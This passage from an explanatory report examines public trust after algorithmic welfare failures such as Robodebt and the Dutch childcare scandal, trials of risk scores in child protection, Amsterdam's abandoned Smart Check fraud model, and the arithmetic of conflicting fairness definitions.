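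But the 69% was probably unusually high. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports that the pandemic seems to have lifted trust in many countries in 2020 and 2021, and that trust had often fallen back by 2023, so some decline was likely even without a scandal. In early 2021 the Netherlands also had one of the highest infection rates in the West and one of the slowest vaccination programmes. The scandal was not new by then either, since the junior minister responsible for taxation, Menno Snel, had resigned over it in December 2019, a few months before most Dutch people said they trusted the government.

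The prime minister, Mark Rutte, lost little or no support at first. Soon after he resigned, the political scientist Simon Otjes wrote in *The Dutch government has been rocked by scandal* that polls showed no sign of damage to Rutte or his party and suggested that the party would gain seats. Otjes thinks that earlier scandals had done Rutte no lasting harm and that many voters approved of how he had handled the pandemic. Voters may also have lacked an alternative, since parties of the left and right had both supported the campaign against fraud. The Labour leader, who had been social affairs minister in an earlier coalition, resigned over the scandal a day before Rutte did.

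Support for Rutte is a poor measure of trust in government, because a voter can like the prime minister and still distrust the tax authority. It would be better to compare trust in the tax authority with trust in other agencies over the same months. The pandemic should have affected trust in all of them, but the scandal should have reduced trust in the tax authority most.

### Australian trust after Robodebt

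The OECD surveyed about 2,000 Australians in late 2021 and another 2,000 in late 2023, counting people as trusting if they chose 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. *Trust levels and drivers of trust in Australian public institutions* reports that the share who trusted the federal government rose from 38% to 46%, while the average across 18 countries fell by two percentage points. The Royal Commission held its hearings and published its report between the two surveys, so trust rose while Australians were learning about Robodebt's worst failures.

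The OECD suggests that the 2022 election may explain part of the rise. The government that had run Robodebt lost, and the survey measures trust in the government of the day. People who voted for the governing party, or would have, are 27 points more likely to trust it than other people are. An Australian who was angry about Robodebt could have trusted the federal government more in 2023 than in 2021 because the ministers she blamed had gone.

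The figure reached 51% in 2025, against an OECD average of 40%. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust* overstates the significance of this, since the OECD has run the survey only three times. All three surveys took place after the government stopped raising debts from averaged income in 2019. Robodebt may already have lowered trust by 2021, in which case some of the later rise was a recovery. It is impossible to tell without a comparable survey from before the scheme.

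Australia also has its own survey of trust in public services, which excludes politicians and policy. In 2025, 62% of people trusted public services, four points more than the year before, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Trust in Australian public services Annual Report 2025* (2025). Among people who had used particular services, 73% trusted those services. This figure excludes anyone who stopped claiming after receiving a false debt, because they are no longer users. The survey can't show what happened to trust during Robodebt either. The report warns against comparing results from before 2023–24 with later ones because the method changed.

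### Why national figures can miss the damage

A scandal can do enormous harm to a group too small to noticeably change the result of a national trust survey. Robodebt's 500,000 victims are about 2.5% of Australia's roughly 20 million adults. If they had trusted the government at the 2023 national rate of 46% and all of them then lost that trust, the national rate would fall to just under 45%. With 2,020 respondents, chance alone can easily move the result by two points in either direction. The 44,000 parents whom the Dutch government compensated are about 0.3% of Dutch adults, so even a total loss of trust among them would not show up in a national survey.

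A fall in trust that shows up in a national survey must therefore come mostly from people who only heard about the failure. If the national figure stays flat, we still learn almost nothing about the people the failure harmed. None of these surveys identifies them, but the surveys do ask about circumstances that many victims probably share. In 2023, Australians who worried about their household's finances were 20 points less likely to trust the federal government than those who did not. Among people who felt that people like them had no say in what the government does, only 18% trusted it, compared with 70% of those who felt they had a say. These gaps may have little to do with any algorithm, but they show that a national average can hide large differences between groups.

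### Trust in the tool, the agency and the government

People can also lose trust in one institution and keep it in another. The OECD's analysis of its 2025 survey finds that people's experience of public services matters much more for trust in the civil service and local government than for trust in the national government. Trust in the national government depends more on whether people think it handles complex decisions well, for example by using the best available evidence. A benefits system that makes mistakes should therefore reduce trust in the agency first. It would reduce trust in the national government mainly if people saw the mistakes as typical of how ministers make decisions.

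Australia's figures fit this idea loosely. Between 2021 and 2023, trust in the federal civil service rose by four points, half as much as trust in the federal government. The election had replaced the ministers but not the officials. However, the OECD notes that trust generally rose most for the institutions that started with the least trust, which would explain the difference even if Robodebt had no effect.

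In 2025 the OECD surveyed opinions of the tools themselves, asking people how confident they were that government use of AI would achieve six good outcomes. On average, 43% expected services better suited to individual needs, but only 35% expected fair treatment and 32% expected the government to protect their personal information. Another 35% expected none of the six. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) finds that people who trust their government tend to be more hopeful about its use of AI, but that countries with high trust are not necessarily more hopeful. In Norway, for instance, most people trust the national government, yet more than 40% expect none of the six outcomes.

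Australians are more confident than the OECD average on all six, despite having lived through Robodebt, one of the best-known failures of automated government. Perhaps Robodebt didn't matter much to them, or they don't think of it as AI, which it wasn't. Still, the OECD believes past failures partly explain public resistance, which it identified as a possible obstacle in almost half of the government AI projects it reviewed. However, this judgment about the projects doesn't measure how many people resist because of a past failure.

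### Does one failure make people doubt other systems?

Experiments can separate the effect of a scandal from that of other events in the same year, which surveys cannot do. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants and published their plans before collecting the data. In a typical study, everyone read the same short account of a government mistake, but half were told that an algorithm had made it and half that a person had. One account was the story of Tammy Dobbs, who lost 24 hours of weekly care in Arkansas. Participants then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to make such mistakes in another state.

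| What participants rated, from 1 to 7 | Participants | After an algorithm failed | After a person failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of errors in another state's disability benefits | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Likelihood of errors in social security (representative US sample) | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Likelihood of errors in fraud checks (technology workers) | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Reluctance to apply for disability benefits | 299 | 3.15 | 2.63 |
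| Reluctance to apply for family benefits | 201 | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Trust in another police department | 200 | 2.52 | 4.02 |

The gap in expected errors is about half a point, which is modest but very consistent. Longoni and colleagues attribute it to people seeing algorithms as much alike while knowing that humans differ. In one study, the gap disappeared among participants who were told that each state's algorithm came from a different contractor and had little in common with the others. It also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. Participants' knowledge of AI, measured by a 16-question quiz, made no difference.

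The studies show that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. They don't show how far either kind of failure lowers trust, because no group read about a system that worked. This matters most for the police study, where the gap between algorithm and person is biggest. Many people may dislike the idea of police using an algorithm to detect child abuse, whether or not one has ever failed. In the researchers' analysis, the expectation of further mistakes accounts for only about a quarter of the difference (0.36 of 1.5 points).

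One clerk is also a poor comparison for a program that handles a whole state's claims. A reader might reasonably think that the clerk was careless and that her replacement won't be. A fairer comparison would be a faulty manual that every clerk had followed. Longoni and colleagues came close to testing this when they compared an algorithm with a company. Participants still expected more errors from the next algorithm (5.14) than from the next company (4.21).

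The reluctance to apply may be the most important result, because people who don't claim a benefit they need lose money even if the new system is perfect. However, participants only imagined needing the benefit. For disability benefits, even those who had read about the algorithm's failure were on average still inclined to apply.

### What benefit claimants think

Most participants in such studies will never deal with the system themselves. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared people who receive benefits with people who don't, in three studies with 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain. The first study surveyed 987 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, of whom 20% were claimants. Each participant considered 36 versions of a choice between a public servant who would decide a claim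 in eight weeks and an AI program that would decide it one to six weeks faster but wrongly reject 5% to 30% more claims. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

On average, the Americans would accept a loss of 2.4 percentage points in accuracy for each week saved. The 1,462 people recruited in Britain, about half of them on Universal Credit, would accept a loss of 5 points. In both countries, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to use the AI, by 5.9 points on the scale in the United States and 5.7 in Britain.

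These differences are fairly small, but an opinion poll would hide them. With one claimant for every four non-claimants, the American average is only about one point from the non-claimants' view but nearly five points from the claimants' view. A system designed to suit average opinion would mostly suit people who don't use it.

Trying to see the other group's point of view may not correct this. Dong and colleagues asked some participants to answer as they thought the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points in the United States and by 4.2 points in Britain, even though the researchers paid the British participants a small bonus for accurate guesses. British claimants estimated non-claimants' willingness almost exactly. Non-claimants who had received benefits in the past, or who knew a claimant, guessed no better than other non-claimants.

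In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as other people did, even though claimants are the ones waiting for money. The two groups gave accuracy almost the same weight. The usual argument for automating benefits, that people will get their money sooner, therefore appeals less to claimants than to other people.

The British study also asked people whether their trust in the government would rise or fall if it replaced public servants with each program. Their answers closely followed their preferences, and extra mistakes mattered more to them than time saved. This links errors to trust in government, but only through people's predictions of how they would feel. They made those predictions right after saying whether they liked the program, so some may have wanted to be consistent.

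Half of the British participants read that claimants could appeal to a public servant against the AI's decision. They believed it, but it hardly changed their preferences, and the difference was not statistically significant. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a press release about the research, says that the right of appeal slightly increased trust in AI, which is a little stronger than the paper's finding. The study tested the promise of an appeal, and people who had actually won one might feel differently.

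The AI in these studies was at best as accurate as a public servant. Even when the two were equally fast and accurate, British participants leaned slightly towards the public servant, at 45 out of 100. The studies don't show what claimants would think of a program that made fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced.

### Losing control

People may feel uneasy even about a system that hasn't failed. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed 1,198 people in Britain, chosen to resemble the population by sex, age and politics. Each read three short texts, about taxes, welfare benefits and bail. Some texts described officials doing the work as they do now, and others described AI doing it with benefits such as greater efficiency. A third kind described the same benefits but added a paragraph about one drawback, which was either that the government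 might come to depend on the AI and lose its own skilled staff, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody might be able to see how it reached them.

Reading only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale. It also raised the feeling that people were losing control over important decisions, from 4.14 to 4.50. When the text mentioned a drawback, that feeling rose to about 5.4 and trust in government fell below the level for human officials. Which drawback it mentioned made little difference. About two-thirds of the people who read about a drawback wanted the state to use less AI.

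Part of the rise in trust comes from how the researchers measured it. One of their two questions asked whether people could trust the government to make quick and good decisions, and reading a text about efficient AI more or less leads people to say yes. The fall in trust is also to be expected, because the other text plainly stated that people can't challenge the system and included no government reply or safeguard.

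Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which governments use AI more widely because it works, people learn more about it, and trust then falls. Their experiment makes this plausible, but it measured reactions within minutes. The OECD's survey casts some doubt on it, because people who knew more about AI were more optimistic about governments using it. But people who like AI may be more likely to learn about it, so neither result shows what would happen over several years.

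### A formula against a village meeting

In all these experiments, people reacted to a description, but a study in Indonesia gave out real money. In *Targeting the Poor*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012) worked with the government to randomly assign 640 villages to one of three ways of choosing which households would receive a single payment of about $3, roughly a day's wage.

In about a third of the villages, the government used a formula to estimate each household's spending from 49 facts that officials recorded, such as the type of roof, whether the household owned a motorbike and how much schooling its head had. In another third, villagers held a meeting and ranked every household by placing cards along a string that ran from "poorest" to "most well-off". In the remaining villages, people ranked their neighbours in the same way, but officials then applied the formula to the households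 ranked poorest and used it to make the final choice.

The researchers had already surveyed spending in a sample of households, so they could check the results. The formula misclassified 30% of households, either by missing a poor family or by paying one that was not poor. The meetings and the mixed method each misclassified about 33%. By my calculation, a lottery with the same number of winners would have misclassified about 44%. The formula missed half of the poor households. Among the very poorest, the meetings did at least as well as the formula.

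Villagers preferred the meetings. People in villages that held them made 60% fewer complaints than people in the formula villages. In Central Java, where the researchers interviewed households afterwards, 57% of people in the formula villages said the list had left out a poor family. The share was 19 percentage points lower in the meeting villages. Village heads were 38 percentage points more likely to call the method appropriate if their village had held a meeting. The meetings also cost less, at about $65 a village compared with $146 for the formula.

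The villagers didn't think the decisions made at the meetings were worse, so their acceptance of those decisions doesn't show that people will accept worse decisions if they have a say in them. They cared about a family's ability to earn as well as what it spent, and they considered widows poorer than their spending suggested. The lists from the meetings matched the villagers' own ratings of who was poor much better than the formula's lists did. The formula was more accurate only by the government's measure of poverty, which differed from the villagers'.

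Under the mixed method, villagers went through the whole ranking exercise, but a formula made the final decision. They were hardly more satisfied than villagers who had no meeting, although they complained less often. This result should worry any government that plans to consult the public and then let a formula decide.

People can be satisfied with public services without trusting them. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Headline results* (2025), 28% of Australians who distrusted public services were still satisfied with them. Some Indonesian villagers may also have kept quiet because they had ranked their neighbours in public, and a meeting that works for $3 might cause conflict over a monthly income. Indonesia's national cash programme, which paid about $10 a month, drew up its lists with help from neighbourhood leaders and a formula. The World Bank estimated that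 it missed 47% of the poor households it was meant to reach. People protested about the lists, with some justification, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part. These protests and refusals are stronger evidence than any survey answer that errors can make people less willing to cooperate with a government.

### When is distrust the right response?

Increasing public trust may be the wrong goal for a government. Some of Robodebt's victims believed the letters and paid money they did not owe, while others doubted the letters, went to court and ended the scheme. It would have been unhealthy for the public to keep trusting the benefits agency during Robodebt. The OECD similarly says that trust which rises and falls with performance gives institutions a reason to improve.

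How widely distrust should spread depends on what caused the failure. Longoni and colleagues say that people "overgeneralize" when they distrust one state's program because another's failed, since governments buy or build their algorithms separately and the programs usually have nothing to do with each other. That is often true, but sometimes the same system is used in several places, or separate systems share a flaw. Someone who heard that the Dutch fraud scorecard was baseless in one town was right to doubt it in the next. Michigan and Australia built their systems separately, but both had the same flaw with averaging, so someone who knew about Michigan would have had good reason to ask how Australia calculated its debts.

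Sometimes the failure goes beyond the software. Australia's Department of Social Services misled the Ombudsman about its legal advice on Robodebt, which is a reason to doubt what the department says about its other programmes, including those that don't use computers. A Dutch parent who lost faith in the whole state after the childcare scandal also had reason to, because parliament and the courts had failed her too.

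For the same reason, some remedies suggested by experiments are risky. Longoni and colleagues recommend telling the public that algorithms differ and stressing that a person oversees them, because both messages made people less suspicious. But the researchers told participants nothing about whether the second algorithm was any good, so the messages would work just as well for a bad system. Hearing that a person was involved would not have helped Robodebt's victims. Evidence that a particular system makes few mistakes would be a better reason to trust it.

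People who have good reason to distrust a benefits system often lose out by avoiding it. Suppose a benefit is worth $4,000, and there is some chance that the agency will wrongly accuse a claimant of fraud and demand the money back with a 400% penalty, as Michigan's did. She would have to pay $20,000 in total. On average, applying is still worthwhile unless the chance of a false accusation is above one in five. But a family with no savings can't average out the risk over many claims, and might sensibly decide not to apply even if the chance were one in fifty. The agency could reduce that family's risk by lowering the penalty or waiting for proof before demanding the money, but not by telling them to have more confidence in the system.

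## Can a carefully built system do better than caseworkers?

An agency that wants people to rely on its system could start by showing that the system leads to better decisions than staff made without it, but most of the agencies described so far never tried. Psychologists have made such comparisons since the 1950s, and formulas have usually done better than experts. Governments began testing their own tools more recently, with mixed results.

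### When formulas beat experts

In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared predictions made by trained people, such as how well a student would do, with predictions made by formulas fitted to past cases. The formulas did better. In 1979 Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed the research that Meehl's book had prompted and found no study in which experts beat a formula that used the same information.

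One of his examples came from his own university, Oregon, where professors rated 111 graduate students in psychology. The admissions committee's original opinions had a correlation of only 0.19 with these ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula based on each student's test score, earlier grades and previous college had a correlation of 0.38. The committee's figure is rough, because only 23 of the students had comparable records.

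At Oregon, a formula that counted every fact equally reached 0.48, which beat both the fitted formula and the committee. Dawes calls such a formula "improper" because its weights are not the best ones for the data. To add up facts measured on different scales, he first takes each one's distance from the average and divides it by the typical spread. Suppose applicants average 650 on a test, with a typical spread of 75 points, and have average grades of 3.5, with a spread of 0.25. An applicant with 750 and 3.3 scores 1.33 − 0.80 = 0.53. One with 680 and 3.7 scores 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20 and ranks higher.

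| What people tried to predict | Human judges, on average | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a psychiatric patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students there | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
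| Oregon professors' ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Dawes and a colleague drew the random weights with only one constraint, that each fact count in the right direction. These formulas still did better than the judges on average, though the judges in the middle two rows were students rather than experts.

Dawes argues that this is because people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and rated how severe each case was. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did. People are also inconsistent. A formula that imitates a person's past decisions usually predicts better than the person, because it always gives the same answer when the information is the same.

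This advantage depends on someone choosing relevant facts and knowing whether each one makes the outcome more or less likely. The Dutch fraud scorecard did not meet this condition, because nobody had shown that its indicators were linked to fraud. The experts in these studies also had no more information than the formula. A caseworker who can ask a question, or notice that an applicant has no feet, may know something the formula does not include.

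Dawes's formulas also predicted rather weakly. A university dean told him that doubling a correlation of 0.2 meant little, since "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that much of a student's future may be unpredictable by any method. His answer is convincing for admissions, because a university has to choose someone and might as well use the better ranking. It is less convincing for fraud investigations, because an agency can choose not to start one, and a formula might predict better than a caseworker but still too weakly to justify searching somebody's home.

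### Trials in child protection

The strongest recent evidence from a government service comes from a county in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They investigate about 30%. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial run there from November 2020 to March 2022 with 4,681 children. For a random half of families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 estimating how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. For the other half, the team saw no score. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

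The developers had trained the model on about 500,000 earlier cases. It relied mostly on the family's history with child protection and did not use the new allegation, which the team read first. The workers could already look up nearly all the information in the score. They did not have to consult the score, but their notes recorded one in at least 73% of the cases where they could consult it.

Foster care is a questionable measure of danger, for the same reasons that critics gave about the similar tool in Allegheny County. Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by judging the results with hospital records, which the model had never used. They counted six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect:

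| Hospital visits per child after the first report | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

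The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and none of the six measures meets that standard alone. An index of harm combining all six fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. The researchers had chosen the six measures before the trial but not the index, and a plain count of visits gives a p-value of 0.10. So the evidence for a benefit is encouraging but not overwhelming. Temporary faults also hid the score from workers for about one in nine of the children meant to have one, and these children did no better than those in the comparison group, which supports the view that showing workers the score helped.

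Social workers who had the score seem to have chosen better among families at every level of risk, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. Grimon and Mills compared the teams' discussion notes and suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The law ruled out a trial in which the score alone made the decision, but in the researchers' simulations, an automatic rule did worse than workers who had the score.

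The effects on inequality are less certain. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and with it the gap almost disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by 50% to 80%, though all of these changes could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported strong statistical evidence for these changes, but Grimon and Mills withdrew that claim after finding an error in how their software ran the test.

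A second trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), found a different pattern. Supervisors in Northampton County saw a risk score for some of 4,752 referrals over 14 months. When they saw the score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, and fewer reports of maltreatment followed. Part of that drop might reflect children no longer living at home. The researchers found no sign that the score widened racial gaps.

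Allegheny County's own tool also looks better in practice than its critics expected. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared decisions before and after the county introduced it in 2016. Staff had been 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than about white children. That gap fell by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals from home within three months fell by about half. This was not a randomised trial, so other changes in those years could have contributed, and two of the researchers had helped to build the tool. People still made the decisions in all three counties, so these results do not support leaving decisions to a program.

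### Amsterdam's fair fraud check

Amsterdam wanted a similar improvement in welfare fraud investigations, a less promising setting. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send the application to investigators, who may ask for bank records or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began work on Smart Check, a model that would eventually take over the caseworker's first decision about whom to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors, keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of the project.

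Officials knew about the Dutch scandals and tried to avoid the same mistakes. They chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that learns a separate effect for each input and adds the effects up, so staff can see what raised a score. The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of past addresses. The city left out sex, nationality, age and postcodes. It consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and Deloitte, and all three approved.

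Amsterdam's Participation Council, whose 15 members include welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed Smart Check. It first heard about the system in autumn 2021, and its criticism persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. In March 2022 the council nevertheless asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that it affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, as in the earlier base-rate example, even a fairly good tool would mostly flag honest people. But Smart Check looked for any significant error, which is probably more common than fraud, so the 3% figure may exaggerate the share of flags that would be wrong.

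The city went ahead and tested Smart Check that May. The model, trained on 3,400 past investigations, was biased even without the sensitive inputs. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

Amsterdam then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The model had learned from the caseworkers' own files, and this may be how it acquired the opposite bias. Suppose caseworkers investigated 100 Dutch applicants on weak suspicions and found 40 errors, and investigated 100 foreign applicants only on strong suspicions and found 60. A model trained on those files would learn to associate foreign applicants with errors and become biased against them, even if errors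 were equally common among all Dutch and all foreign applicants.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality who had made significant errors, and more to those with a Western nationality. After this change, the model was equally likely to wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

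Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city informally, objected that the correction could hide other unfairness. A model that treats migrants fairly on average might still treat migrant women unfairly, and if a city fixed that, it might find the same problem among migrant women in one district. He was right that no finite set of tests can rule this out, but the objection applies to caseworkers too.

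### What happened in the pilot

Between April and July 2023, the city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. Staff still reviewed the same applications, and an investigator checked each flag before anyone began a full inquiry. The model failed on its main aims. It flagged more people than caseworkers did, was no better at picking out the applications that needed investigation, and was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so reporters checked these results by sending tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The reporters also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not checked for.

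The new bias may have arisen because the pilot covered ordinary applicants, whereas the training files covered only people whom caseworkers already found suspicious. A correction that balances errors in one group of people may not balance them in another. Chance could also play a part in a pilot this small. Suppose the model scored 800 men and 800 women who had done nothing wrong, and had a 10% chance of flagging each of them. On average it would wrongly flag 80 people in each group, but in about one pilot in three the two numbers would differ by 12 or more, for example 74 men and 86 women. A gap of that size would be weak evidence of bias, but chance could hardly explain wrongly flagging twice as many women as men.

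Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot in November 2023. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. That is less than a quarter of the savings it had expected in a single year, and a fairly cheap way to learn that the system didn't work. Rotterdam used its model for four years before learning much the same.

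*Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, marks the tool as out of use. But as of its last update in September 2025, it still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot, including a claim the pilot contradicted, that the model can judge which applications deserve investigation better than staff can.

### Why a tool can't be fair in every sense

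Amsterdam had to define fairness before it could test for it. It chose a definition under which honest people in different groups would face the same risk of being wrongly investigated. There are dozens of other mathematical definitions, and some conflict.

Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 applicants. In group A, 200 applications contain a significant error, and in group B, 100 do. In each group, a tool flags 80% of the applications with a significant error and 10% of the correct ones.

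| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with an error | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors flagged | 160 | 80 | 60 |
| Correct applications flagged | 80 | 90 | 30 |
| Honest applicants' chance of a flag | 10% | 10% | 3.3% |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 33% | 53% | 33% |

With the same error rates, honest people in both groups are equally likely to be flagged, as Amsterdam wanted. But flags are less reliable in group B, where more than half are false alarms, so an investigator who takes every flag equally seriously will be unfair to the people flagged in that group. A stricter threshold for group B makes flags equally reliable in both groups, but honest people in group A are then three times as likely to be flagged as those in group B, and the tool misses more errors in group B.

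The conflict comes from arithmetic:

honest people's chance of a flag = (errors ÷ correct applications) × (false alarms ÷ errors flagged) × share of errors caught

For group A this is (200 ÷ 800) × (80 ÷ 160) × 0.8, or 10%. The first term depends on the base rate. If the base rate differs between groups, the result or at least one of the other two terms must differ too, unless the tool is perfect or catches nothing. A better model makes the gaps smaller, but a government still has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept.

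The same arithmetic applies to caseworkers, whose decisions also have error rates, even if nobody calculates them. The arithmetic does not show that group A actually makes more mistakes, because the base rates come from past investigations. If investigators were quicker to call something an error when a foreigner did it, those rates would already be biased.

Amsterdam's choice made sense for a fraud check, because the main harm falls on honest people who have to prove they are not cheating. An agency offering help might care more about reaching the same share of people in need in each group.

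### Go back, try again or stop?

Amsterdam's decision put caseworkers back in charge of choosing whom to investigate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told Pulitzer Center that the city had chosen a process with biases of its own. The city's test had also shown that caseworkers were biased. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare work but has postponed it several times. Going back to caseworkers was reasonable because they were no less accurate than the model, but the test gave the city a good reason to look for the cause of their errors too.

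Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model and test it again. Four months and 1,600 applications were too few to show what a better version could do. But the model had already seemed fair and accurate in internal tests, and neither result held in use. Another round would have needed a clear standard, set in advance, for when to give up. As Dawes's results suggest, it could also have started by checking whether adding up a few facts with equal weights worked just as well.

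De Zwart and the Participation Council thought the city should not score applicants at all. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had helped develop Smart Check, came round to a similar view and said the city would not use AI to assess applicants again. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the council, agreed that caseworkers discriminated as well. She and other advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lag behind the cost of living and rules that make people document every change in their lives. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. False alarms from such a tool would do much less harm, since the worst result for most people would be an unnecessary letter.

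Smart Check offered its users less than the Colorado tool did. The Colorado score saved busy teams from searching through years of records, and they could weigh it against a new allegation. Smart Check used only 15 facts about the applicant, and was meant to make a judgment that caseworkers were already making from the full application.

### Would random checks do as well?

In May 2026 the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, a Dutch advisory body set up partly because of the childcare benefits scandal, called for a much broader halt. Its *Principes voor profilering* (2026) recommends that the government stop its current and planned data-driven profiling, which selects people by characteristics or behaviour found in data, and that agencies check people at random or check everyone instead. If the government insists on profiling, the commission would first require it to prove that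 the profiling is necessary and does not discriminate, which is close to the presumption Wang and colleagues proposed.

The commission argues that the tax authority, the student finance agency and a city's welfare office might all check the same family, each having decided that its own profile is proportionate. Because no agency can see the total, the commission wants one central regulator to consider the combined effect. It also argues that profiling could weaken compliance, because people outside the profile may realise that nobody is likely to check them.

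Its report says that agencies often have no evidence that profiling works better than random checks. Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the subcommittee behind the report, went further in an interview with the University of Amsterdam, saying that research shows random sampling to be "just as effective, if not more effective", but he did not name a study. The report supports its general doubts about effectiveness with an article on whether ethnic profiling can catch terrorists. But terrorists are so rare that almost any method of selecting them will fail, whereas errors in benefit claims are common.

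If "effective" means finding more errors per check, his claim conflicts with the available figures. Rotterdam's model was poor but still beat chance. In every 1,000 investigations, it found about 105 more breaches than random selection would have, and so investigated about 105 fewer people who had done nothing wrong. Britain's model for Universal Credit advances did even better. The agencies themselves reported both results, and a profile that nobody has evaluated, like the student finance agency's, may be no better than chance.

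The stronger argument for random checks is that they spread the burden more evenly. Rotterdam chose the people for its 1,000 or so investigations a year from the 3,000 with the highest scores. Someone who stayed in that group for four years had roughly an 80% chance of being investigated at least once, while someone outside it had almost none. With random selection, everyone's chance over the same period would have been about 13%. Many people would accept finding fewer errors in return for that. The commission's argument would be more convincing if it openly acknowledged this trade-off, because agencies that drop a working model will investigate more honest people for each error they find.

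As a compromise, an agency could investigate a mix of scored and randomly chosen cases, and limit how often it investigates the same person without a new reason. Random selection is the usual remedy when an agency's records confirm its own suspicions, and it would mean that people outside the profile could also be investigated.

Checking everyone works well when the check is light, as when Australia's benefits agency fills in income reports from payroll data, but it can also be very intrusive. Until 2007 Amsterdam sent someone to the home of every welfare applicant, and Smart Check was partly meant to spare honest applicants such treatment.

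Neither alternative would suit child protection. If the Colorado county chose the 30% of reports it investigates by lottery, a report of a serious injury would have the same chance of being investigated as a report of an untidy kitchen. Investigating every report would more than triple the number of families visited, and some of them would find the visit itself traumatic.

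## What can be checked before a system is used?

Amsterdam learned that Smart Check didn't work by piloting it on real applications, and it was prepared to stop if the pilot failed. Few governments require agencies to do this. More often they require or recommend that officials fill in a questionnaire, run statistical tests or publish a description of the system. These checks are cheaper than a pilot and can happen earlier, but in most of them the agency that wants to use the system also judges the results.

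### Testing for validity and bias

A *validity test* checks whether a tool predicts what it is supposed to, and whether it does so better than chance or the existing method. A *bias test* checks whether it treats groups of people differently. The agency or its supplier usually runs both on past cases, which may be a skewed sample.

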